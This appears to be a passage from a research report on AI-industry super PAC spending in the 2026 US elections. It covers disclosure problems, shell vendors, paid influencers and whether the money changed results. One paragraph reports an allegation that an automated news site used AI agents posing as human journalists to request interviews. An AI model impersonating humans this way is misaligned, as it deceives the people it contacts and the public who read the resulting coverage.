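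Most published totals for AI money leave out state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a Tech Influence Watch count of $55.5 million in spending by mid-August, but that figure covers federal races. Transformer lists $5.06 million of AI-linked spending in Texas, including $1.49 million in "TX House District 35", which is a seat in Congress, not the state legislature. Including Meta's spending on state candidates in Texas would raise the Texas total by about a quarter.

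### Meta's state super PACs

Meta, which develops its own AI models, concentrated on the states. In August 2025 it announced a committee for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. In September it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for state races across the country. CIO Dive reported that the company was worried about restrictive state laws and pointed to more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced that year. In the spring 2026 primaries, Meta used two more committees, one for Republicans in Texas and one for Democrats in Illinois.

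Meta gave the Texas committee, Forge the Future Project, $1.365 million in February alone, and the committee spent more than $1.2 million before the March primary, according to Waltens in Texas Scorecard. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported the same total.

| Texas candidates supported by Forge the Future Project | Office | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | State comptroller | About $495,000 |
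| Trent Ashby | State Senate | About $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | About $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | About $152,000 |
| Eight incumbents | State House | About $9,000 to $38,000 each |

The eight House members received about $27,000 each on average. That small a sum would rarely save an incumbent in trouble, but it could earn goodwill from legislators likely to return to Austin. Waltens wrote that lawmakers expected to revisit AI and data center regulation in their next session. Meta, which owns data center campuses in Texas, had not said publicly which laws it wanted from the people it supported.

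In Illinois, Meta's committee Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four legislative candidates. Only Paul Kendrick won his primary. Jamie Andrade, a sitting state representative, lost his seat, and Aja Kearney and Adam Braun also lost, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

A super PAC funded by the sports betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel supported the same three losing candidates. Its candidates won the seven other races it entered that day, so Meta may have chosen three difficult contests. Still, the losses show that outspending an opponent does not guarantee a win in a small district, as Adams also found in Utah.

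None of this known spending went to attacks on sponsors of AI safety bills. But supporting one candidate hurts the opponent, and legislators may notice that only Meta's allies receive its help. Meta's approach therefore resembles the reward side of Fairshake's method, without the public punishment that Leading the Future attempted in New York.

### What the two networks spent in state races

Leading the Future named four states as starting points in 2025, but almost all of its known election spending went to congressional races. The main exception was Florida, where it funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). NPR described Florida as a center of the state-level fight over AI regulation. A governor can sign or veto any AI bill the legislature passes, so one race for governor can matter more to the industry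 than several legislative seats.

Public First also entered a race for governor, supporting Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee. By July, Carson planned to take part in 50 to 60 races before the midterms ended, but the group's federal reports do not show how many of these were for state legislatures or how much it spent on them.

This emphasis on Congress makes sense because the networks' main dispute was over preemption, and a vote in Congress could decide the fate of many state bills at once.

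### Other lawmakers who supported AI rules

The cryptocurrency industry spent against some candidates who had supported AI rules. La Shawn Ford, an Illinois state representative, had supported bills to regulate both AI and cryptocurrency. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent nearly $2.5 million against him in the March 2026 Democratic primary for a US House seat, but he won, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). At least four other groups also spent against him or for his opponents.

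Fairshake and Leading the Future share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. But Ford's record on crypto is enough to explain Fairshake's attack. Calling it punishment for supporting AI rules would require evidence of Fairshake's reasons.

Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who had supported regulating the crypto industry, ran for another open House seat. Fairshake spent about $817,000 against him, and Think Big spent $1.4 million supporting one of his rivals, Jesse Jackson Jr. Donna Miller won, Jackson came second and Peters came third. IPM Newsroom doubted that the attacks had much effect, because Peters finished so far behind.

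Leading the Future even helped some politicians who wanted to regulate AI. Sludge (2026) reported that Think Big had endorsed Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who had proposed federal rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. Her proposal addresses unfair decisions rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models, and federal rules do not create the patchwork of state laws that the network complained about. The network also did not attack Micah Lasher, who is a closer comparison with Bores because he co-sponsored the same state law.

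### Did the industry target sponsors systematically?

The table covers the state lawmakers most relevant to this question. "No known attack" means no known spending against the candidate by Leading the Future or Meta.

| Lawmaker | AI bill | Pressure | Election result in 2026 | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | RAISE Act, lead sponsor | $8.16 million in opposition from Think Big | Lost the US House primary | Signed in 2025 after a rewrite |
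| Micah Lasher, Democrat, New York | RAISE Act, co-sponsor | No known attack | Won a US House seat | Signed in 2025 after a rewrite |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | SB 1047 and SB 53, author | No known attack | Won a US House seat | SB 1047 vetoed in 2024; SB 53 signed in 2025 |
| Doug Fiefia, Republican, Utah | HB 286, sponsor | White House asked him to drop the bill; no known attack | Won the primary and general election for state Senate | Appears to have failed |
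| La Shawn Ford, Democrat, Illinois | Supported state AI and crypto regulation | Nearly $2.5 million in opposition from the crypto group Fairshake | Won the US House primary | No single bill at issue |

These five cases do not show that AI super PACs regularly tried to defeat legislators for sponsoring safety bills. An AI super PAC network attacked one of the five. It did not attack the legislator who wrote the best-known state AI bills, a co-sponsor of the law that had made Bores a target, or a Republican whose bill the White House wanted to stop.

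The cases fit a narrower claim, that the network tried to make an example of one bill sponsor. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores. Spending that much on one race looks more like an attempt to deter other lawmakers than a plan to remove sponsors one by one, especially since a state legislative race can cost less than a tenth as much.

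These five lawmakers are also a small and unusual group. Four of them ran for Congress, where spending appears in federal reports, and all five attracted press coverage. A first-term legislator who lost a primary after $50,000 of attack mailers, or who withdrew a bill after a private call from a lobbyist, would be much harder to find. The best test would use each state's campaign finance records to compare spending against every sponsor of a frontier AI bill who ran in 2026 with spending against similar legislators who had sponsored no such bill.

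## What did the advertisements say, and could voters tell who paid for them?

Both AI networks ran ads that often left out AI and presented candidates as friends or enemies of Donald Trump, depending on the audience. The ads named a committee such as Think Big or Jobs and Democracy as their sponsor, and few voters knew who was behind these committees. In an April 2026 Politico poll, only 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future. Public records identify that network's main donors but not the firms that made its ads. Most of the Public First network's money came from a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

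### Opposite messages about Trump

In an investigation for Bellingcat, a group that works from public online records, Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Her examples are political videos shown in the United States between January 1 and October 23, 2026, and come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a searchable archive of advertisements on the company's services.

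Leading the Future funded two committees whose advertisements took opposite sides on MAGA, Trump's political movement. In Utah, Think Big told Democrats that they could trust Ben McAdams, a candidate for Congress, because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober to Republicans as a "MAGA warrior". The Public First network did much the same within Texas, where Defending Our Values backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz with an advertisement that appeared to support Trump, while Jobs and Democracy backed the Democrat Colin Allred with one that appeared to criticize Trump. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

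NBC News found that neither network mentioned AI in its early advertisements for the Texas and North Carolina primaries, at the start of the election year. In Oregon, the Leading the Future network supported Representative Val Hoyle, and ArcaMax quoted an advertisement that praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs.

Google's archive does not cover television, mail or advertisements on other companies' platforms, so Bellingcat's findings describe online video better than they describe the campaigns as a whole. Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, keeps its own library of advertisements from ten committees (*Elections 2026*, 2026), but it warns that it cannot catalog every digital one. A Florida Politics article quoted in a Campaign Legal Center (2026) legal complaint describes one exception, in which Leading the Future put resources into messages about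 AI as well as into Byron Donalds's campaign for governor.

### Why an AI group advertises on other issues

In 2024, Fairshake advertised on whatever subject would win votes, and the same reasoning applies to AI super PACs. Suppose a committee can reach 50,000 primary voters with one advertisement. If a message about AI policy would persuade 1% of them and a message about immigration would persuade 3%, the immigration message would win 1,500 votes instead of 500, and the candidate's position on AI bills would be the same either way.

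Leading the Future could lose votes by advertising about AI. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A Heatmap News poll found 71% opposed to data centers and 21% in favor. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, argued that committees for unpopular causes therefore attack their opponents on unrelated subjects, and that Leading the Future's messages would "almost certainly be dishonest". Think Big's advertisements against Alex Bores fit his description. They accused Bores of "enabling ICE", according to *The Influence Machine*, although the network objected to his AI bill. "Dishonest" is too strong for some of the other advertisements, since a claim about a candidate's record on drug prices can be accurate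 but omit the sponsor's reason for choosing that candidate.

Public First's committees also avoided the subject, and unpopularity cannot explain why. In Politico's April poll, reported in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), respondents were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules. But a voter can favor AI regulation and still care far more about Trump or the cost of living. In a Republican primary, a call for AI rules could also put a candidate at odds with the president, and in any race it might prompt questions about which AI company's employees had paid for the advertisement.

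Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does discuss AI openly, but it focuses on the industry rather than a candidate. Its director, Nathan Leamer, told Politico in January that the most effective messages would be about reviving American manufacturing and giving consumers useful tools.

If a candidate wins after weeks of advertisements about MAGA or drug companies, the victory is poor evidence of what the district thinks about AI.

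### From the name on the screen to the donor

Federal law requires a super PAC to put its own name on its advertisements, but not the names of its donors. Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia argue in Techdirt's *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) that political committees draw influence from their names as well as their money. Almost anyone could support the phrases "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy", and neither name indicates a connection to AI.

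A determined viewer could still trace a Think Big advertisement to its donors. Think Big's FEC reports list Leading the Future as its main funder, and Leading the Future's reports list Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Some political groups prevent this before the vote by using "pop-up" super PACs, which form shortly before a primary and time their spending so that their first donor reports come afterward. The Intercept (2026) noted that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had instead set up separate Republican and Democratic affiliates.

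The same search for a Jobs and Democracy advertisement leads mostly to Public First Action. Voters can't trace the money further unless the nonprofit or a donor discloses the source, as Anthropic did with its restricted gifts. In April, Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, according to Axios.

Even when a donation is disclosed, voters can learn of it too late to consider it when they vote. Politico reported Dario Amodei's May gift to the Public First super PAC on July 16, about three weeks after the New York primary.

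### The two Delaware companies

The dispute over Leading the Future's disclosures concerns where its money went. A super PAC must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The reports normally show which firms filmed its advertisements, conducted its polls and printed its mail. But if the super PAC pays one company, which then hires all the others, only the first company appears in the reports.

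On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had broken the law in this way. The figures below run through about the end of April.

| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Main payee | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Date the company registered in Delaware | October 30, 2025 | October 30, 2025 |
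| Company's reported address | Private mailbox service in Sparks, Nevada | Mail center in Reno, Nevada |
| Amount paid to the company | $6.5 million | Over $4.1 million |
| Share of the super PAC's spending | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Company's other known political clients | None | American Mission Florida, also funded by Leading the Future |

Neither company had a website. Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, television, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, a range that a new firm would rarely provide by itself. Campaign Legal Center concluded that both companies were shells that passed the money to established vendors.

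Using a middleman is not always illegal. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee did not have to list its vendor's subcontractors. The campaign's vendor was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. In later cases, the commission required committees to name the final payee when the vendor only passed the money on. In one, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, had paid for phone calls through his media firm to hide his dealings with a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

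The case against the two AI committees rests on circumstantial evidence. The matching registration dates and the lack of outside clients make it hard to believe that Lantern and Summit Ridge are ordinary independent firms. But Campaign Legal Center has not shown who owns them or who ultimately received the money, and it acknowledges that public records do not reveal whether they have employees. The law is also less settled than the complaint suggests. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought the duty to name subcontractors applied only when the vendor merely passed the money on. Campaign Legal Center has challenged that dismissal in court.

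The complaint's list of Leading the Future's donors probably counts the same $50 million twice, once under Andreessen Horowitz and once under the firm's two founders, though this does not affect the allegation about vendors.

Campaign Legal Center suggests in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that vendors might want to stay hidden because working against AI regulation is controversial and because politicians press consulting firms to serve only one party, while this network helps both. Voters also have a practical interest in the vendors' names, because a super PAC and a campaign that share a vendor can use it to coordinate illegally, which is much harder to detect when the vendor does not appear in the reports. The practice extends beyond AI money, since Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against a pop-up super PAC called Lead Left and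 against a Republican candidate in Texas.

Payments continued after the complaint. By late October, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Any formal answer it gave the FEC would stay confidential until the case closed.

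The FEC could not rule on the complaint before the election. It had two members in October, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), and it needs four for a quorum. Its staff kept processing reports, but the commission had been unable to act on enforcement cases for more than a year and a half, as Greenwood reported in *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks* (2026). On December 1, the Senate Rules Committee advanced two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). If the full Senate confirms both, the commission will have four members, and any one of them could block an investigation because opening one takes four votes.

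### Influencers, fake accounts and an automated news site

FEC reports also omit most messages that promote a policy without mentioning a candidate. Build American AI paid social media influencers to post such messages, as Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED's *Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. On April 1, 2026, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labeled the video an advertisement but did not name Build American AI as the sponsor.

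Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, an agency recruiting for it, invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. According to excerpts published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), the agency offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. A sample script had the creator warn that China might obtain personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and end with "I'm Team USA!!!" This evidence makes the campaign the best documented of the online campaigns.

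The evidence is weaker for a larger operation on X. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell reported in November that more than 80 influencers had "likely" taken money to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. He traced their links to a tracking address that he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. He identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, but only one post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that David Sacks backed, and three of the promoted articles favored caution about AI. The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but they do not identify each campaign's client. Urban Legend declined to comment.

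In June, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that scrutinizes AI companies and publishes Model Republic, reported that several fake accounts were connected to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China opinions and memes that encouraged violence to stop the technology. Politico later called the account a "strawman" for the arguments that Leading the Future attributed to its opponents. In its reply, Build American AI did not dispute the connection but said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. An account like this could do more damage than an ordinary advertisement, because readers might take its threats as the real views of people who favor AI safety rules.

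Model Republic had also alleged in April that Leading the Future was linked to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site. The site allegedly used AI agents that posed as human journalists to request interviews, and it published nearly 100 articles containing real people's quotes. Its coverage closely matched the network's policy goals and targeted researchers and advocates who were wary of rapid AI development. This is weak evidence of shared funding, since a site can agree with a super PAC without taking its money. The network's FEC reports could not confirm or rule out a link, because Think Big and American Mission list almost nothing except payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge, and Build American AI does not have to itemize its spending in FEC reports.

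### How few voters knew the groups

Politico's poll is the best measure of what the public knew. An independent polling firm, also called Public First, conducted it in April.

| Organization | Americans who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| National Rifle Association | 48% |
| Planned Parenthood Action Fund | 36% |
| Leading the Future | 9% |
| Fairshake | 3% |

When asked which interest was spending the most on the midterms, 29% of respondents chose oil and gas, more than chose AI or crypto groups. That answer was wrong, according to Viral Trends Report. Even the 9% figure for name recognition may be too high, since some people tell pollsters they recognize a name when they do not. Awareness probably grew after April, especially in Manhattan, where the candidates argued about AI money in their debates.

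Voters who learned about the money tended to dislike it. An October poll in key states found that voters considered AI campaign money more toxic than money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many people don't judge political money until they know its source. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who favors AI regulation, advised his party to "make their spending an issue".

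## Did the spending win elections?

Most candidates the AI networks supported in 2026 won, but there is little evidence that the networks' money was the reason. Leading the Future spent mainly on favorites. By the morning after the November 3 election, results were known in two of the competitive general elections it had spent on, and its candidates had lost both. One was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent more than in any other general election. The Public First network got the result it wanted in two of three competitive general elections, but Alex Bores lost the New York primary after the network spent $15 million supporting him, its largest expense of the year.

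### What the AI groups spent

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Molly White runs alongside her newsletter Citation Needed. The total appeared in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), two days after the vote. The Leading the Future network spent $37.3 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and Public First's three super PACs spent at least $25 million. Most of the remaining $16 million or so came from smaller groups, such as Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

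| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | All AI-focused PACs, federal races | $55.5 million | Jenkins |
| October 29 | Both networks, congressional primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| November 5 | All AI super PACs, 68 congressional seats | $79 million | Stan |
| November 22 | Leading the Future network, 50 races | $37.3 million | Citation Needed |
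| December 1 | Public First's three super PACs | At least $25 million | Transformer |

Leading the Future shifted its spending toward Republicans as the year went on. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* put its spending at $24.7 million, including $9.3 million supporting Republicans. By November 22, its support for Republicans had doubled to $18.8 million, while its support for Democrats had grown by only $3.1 million. About three-quarters of its spending after the July count therefore helped Republicans, but Democrats won control of Congress that year (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

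### The Illinois primaries

Illinois was an early test for the AI and crypto industries. An unusually large number of its congressional seats had no incumbent running in March 2026, so outside money could make a difference in the Democratic primaries. Brown (2026) concluded in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the two industries mostly lost.

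Crypto groups suffered the largest loss. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton's Senate campaign, and crypto groups spent millions more on her main rivals, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly. Stratton won the nomination and then the seat.

AI spending was much smaller and had mixed results. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent heavily on two House candidates: $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd District and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th. Both were former members of Congress whom many voters already knew. Jackson, who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. Bean won her primary, according to Transformer.

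Brown also reported that Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, spent about $1 million on negative campaigning against Jackson, but Citation Needed's July count shows no spending by the network against any Democrat. The committee may have reported the purchase as support for one of Jackson's rivals, in which case the FEC data would list it under the rival's name.

The Illinois results are hard to read as a verdict on AI policy. The advertisements, like those in other states, rarely referred to technology. Brown wrote that both AI committees opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation, so voters could not have used the committees to tell the two sides apart. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that people were wary of AI but did not yet know what to think about it, and that it was hard to say who was a progressive or a moderate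 on the subject.

Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries. In April, Fox News reported that the group was "fresh off a string of primary wins" and would spend $1.5 million on three more candidates: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jackson had lost.

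### The retreat to safe seats

The two networks put most of their primary money into contests with an uncertain outcome, but spent mostly on predictable races in the fall. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records and independent race ratings. That is roughly $3 million of about $60 million in combined spending.

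Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The remaining money was enough to have tripled its general election spending.

Rick Claypool, a research director at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI systems that might take people's jobs. By this account, the networks stayed out of close races because their help had become embarrassing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

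The networks also had an older reason to avoid close general elections, since helping either candidate means taking sides in the fight for control of Congress. Public anger may have strengthened this preference for safe seats, but the spending records don't show whether it did. Leading the Future made one large exception to this preference.

### South Carolina

Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the South Carolina Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026. She had almost no record on AI. But in an August debate she said that the country needed to build data centers, while many other Republicans were avoiding the subject, according to Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

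Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. A group supporting Democratic Senate candidates ran an advertisement saying data centers were paying for Graham's campaign so they would face no regulations. By October 28, a New York Times/Siena poll had the candidates tied at 48%, in a state Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024.

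Leading the Future responded by spending more. Its Republican arm, American Mission, was already supporting Graham, and in mid-October a new committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for her too. All $2.51 million of the new committee's spending went to her race, according to Transformer, but Andrews won.

Published figures for the network's spending on Graham differ by more than $1 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election. Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed's count had reached $5.2 million by November 22. Most of the increase probably comes from late reports. The $4.1 million and $5.2 million figures cover the whole cycle, including Graham's primary runoff, so they overstate what the network spent against Andrews.

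The race was a poor place to spend in one respect, because part of Graham's problem was who supported her. Advertisements can help a candidate voters don't know, but each new purchase by a committee that favored data centers gave Andrews another example of that support. This does not prove that the money lost Graham votes overall, since her own remark in the debate would have led to the nickname anyway.

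### How a group can win 90% of its races

Both networks have described their results as successes. Leading the Future publicized its primary wins in the spring. After the November vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. Such claims depend heavily on which races a group enters, as the crypto industry's figures show.

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. White counts 92 races rather than 93, but the overall win rate is nearly the same.

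Suppose a group backs *F* favorites, who always win, and picks its side by tossing a coin in *C* competitive races. Its expected win rate is

(*F* + *C*/2) / (*F* + *C*)

If all 74 of Fairshake's favorites had won, along with half of its candidates in the 18 competitive races, it would have won 83 of 92 races, or 90%. It actually won 84. A group could raise its win rate by backing more favorites.

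Measuring success by dollars instead of races gives a different result, because groups spend little on favorites and a great deal on close races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates. The group lost three of the four competitive general elections it entered, and it spent $58.6 million on those three.

The same gap appears in the primaries when crypto and AI money are combined. On election night, White's *Election results* showed that the super PACs had met their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but those primaries had received 72% of their money.

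The next table applies these tests to the two AI networks. The percentages in the first three rows are upper limits, based on the assumption that Graham, Jackson and Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, were the only losers Leading the Future supported, and that Bores and Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, were the only losers Public First supported. They also include Bores's defeat as a success for Leading the Future.

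| Measure | Leading the Future network | Public First super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful races or candidates | At most 47 of 50 races (94%) | At most 11 of 13 supported candidates (85%) |
| Share of money on the winning side | At most 81% | At most about 40% |
| The same share without the Bores race | At most 76% | At most about 90% |
| Competitive general elections, by race | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
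| Competitive general elections, by money | None of $5.7 million | 47% of $1.8 million |

The share of money spent on the winning side was about twice as high for Leading the Future as for Public First, but Public First is ahead if the Bores race is excluded. A small shift of votes in that Manhattan primary would have reversed the comparison. Public First's figures also omit the $3.5 million that its nonprofit gave to support Scott Wiener, who won in San Francisco.

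The last two rows cover only the races that White classed as competitive and that had a result by the morning of November 4:

- **South Carolina Senate:** Leading the Future spent $5.2 million for Graham, who lost.
- **North Carolina's 1st District:** Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her primary. She lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.
- **Alabama's 2nd District:** Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary. He lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, although the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.
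- **Colorado's 8th District:** Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel.
- **Nebraska Senate:** Public First spent $263,000 to help the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, in his primary. He kept his seat.

Five races are too few to rank the networks. In three of them, the network spent its money in the primary and got the nominee it wanted, so the November result does not measure the effect of that spending. Montana's 1st District, where American Mission had spent $590,428 on Flint, was still too close to call.

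The timing of the ratings also makes the record in close races look somewhat worse than spring ratings would have. White's tracker uses ratings from the Cook Political Report, an independent election forecaster, as they stood on October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. By then, a seat that Republicans usually win might be rated competitive because its Republican candidate was in trouble. When Leading the Future announced its support for Flint in April, Fox News described Flint's district as reliably Republican. Leading the Future was backing a favorite who later turned out to be vulnerable.

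The tracker can also overstate the importance of a win. White records a goal as achieved when a candidate the industry supported wins or one it opposed loses. Bores's loss therefore counts as a success for Leading the Future, although the group helped send another supporter of New York's AI safety law to Congress.

### Would the same candidates have won or lost anyway?

Election results alone can't show what the money did, because the networks did not choose candidates at random. If a group picks strong candidates, they will often win even if its advertising has no effect. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan when Leading the Future announced its support for them. Republicans with the president's endorsement usually win their primaries, so both would probably have won without the network's spending. Public First helped Ricketts in his primary when he was already a sitting senator.

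The national swing toward Democrats pushed the general election results the other way. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Alliance for a Better Future, which belongs to neither network, spent about $2.1 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Its Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

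Kansas is a useful comparison for South Carolina because Trump won both states by wide margins in 2024. AI groups spent only $81,000 to help Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, about a sixtieth of what Leading the Future spent on Graham, and Marshall also lost his seat. In Texas, Democrat James Talarico defeated Ken Paxton in a Senate race where White lists crypto spending but none from AI groups. Republicans in conservative states lost that night with and without AI money, so Graham might well have lost in any case.

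Other large spenders also did badly. *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The Democratic swing explains more of this pattern, including the AI networks' defeats in November, than any feature of AI politics does.

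### How much did anger about AI matter?

Voters rejected data centers, the visible part of the AI industry, in 40 of 41 ballot measures in 2026, according to Stan. Those votes are better evidence of public opinion than the candidates' results, because a ballot measure covers one subject and has no party label. They still overstate national opposition, since people are most likely to organize a measure where a data center is already unpopular.

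A CNN poll in September found that more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, Rouhandeh reported. That is in line with the AP-NORC poll on the speed of AI development and Gallup's on local data centers. None of these polls measured how many people would change their vote because of AI. Axios found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing primaries on the AI issue alone.

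Data centers hurt Republicans more than Democrats. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Rouhandeh reported that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97. Voters angry about a data center in 2026 therefore usually had a reason to choose the Democrat, so the effect of that anger is hard to separate from the swing to Democrats.

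Changing position late did not necessarily help a candidate. Jon Husted had welcomed data centers to Ohio as lieutenant governor. In the Senate, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the electrical upgrades that data centers need. Groups skeptical of AI still spent more against him than against any other candidate, and he lost to Sherrod Brown.

Someone may also vote against a data center because of electricity prices, noise or water use and have no opinion on safety rules for frontier models, such as a requirement that developers report dangerous behavior by their models. Public First was right that the industry's side did badly that night. But because Andrews's slogan concerned data centers, her victory is weak evidence that voters in South Carolina wanted the kind of law that Bores and Wiener wrote.

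### What research finds about political advertising

Experiments give some idea of what the networks could have expected from their spending. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left a random group alone, then added nine experiments of their own. The average effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

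They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people long before election day, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns could also persuade when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign made an unusual effort to find voters who would object to those positions. Contact was more likely to change votes in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. The experiments mostly tested mail, phone calls and visits, so they are less informative about television, on which super PACs spend heavily.

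Studies of television advertising suggest that its effects are real but small or brief. In 2006, the campaign of Governor Rick Perry of Texas let researchers randomize where and when his early advertisements ran. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) found a large gain in his support in the week an advertisement aired, but most of the gain had disappeared a week or two later. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighboring counties in different television markets and found that advertising moved more votes in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about congressional and state candidates.

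Studies disagree about whether primaries are different. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments and found similarly small effects in the primaries and the general election. But viewers already had opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the finding may not apply to a candidate like Donna Miller, whom few voters in her Illinois House district knew much about.

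This research supports the networks' early decision to concentrate on primaries. It gives them less reason to expect large effects from advertising in a general election such as Graham's, where both parties were already advertising heavily and most voters could choose by party. Even a small effect could have mattered in Graham's race, though, because it was tied a week before the vote. Building the Future's advertisements ran close enough to election day that Graham's loss is unlikely to be explained by their effects fading.

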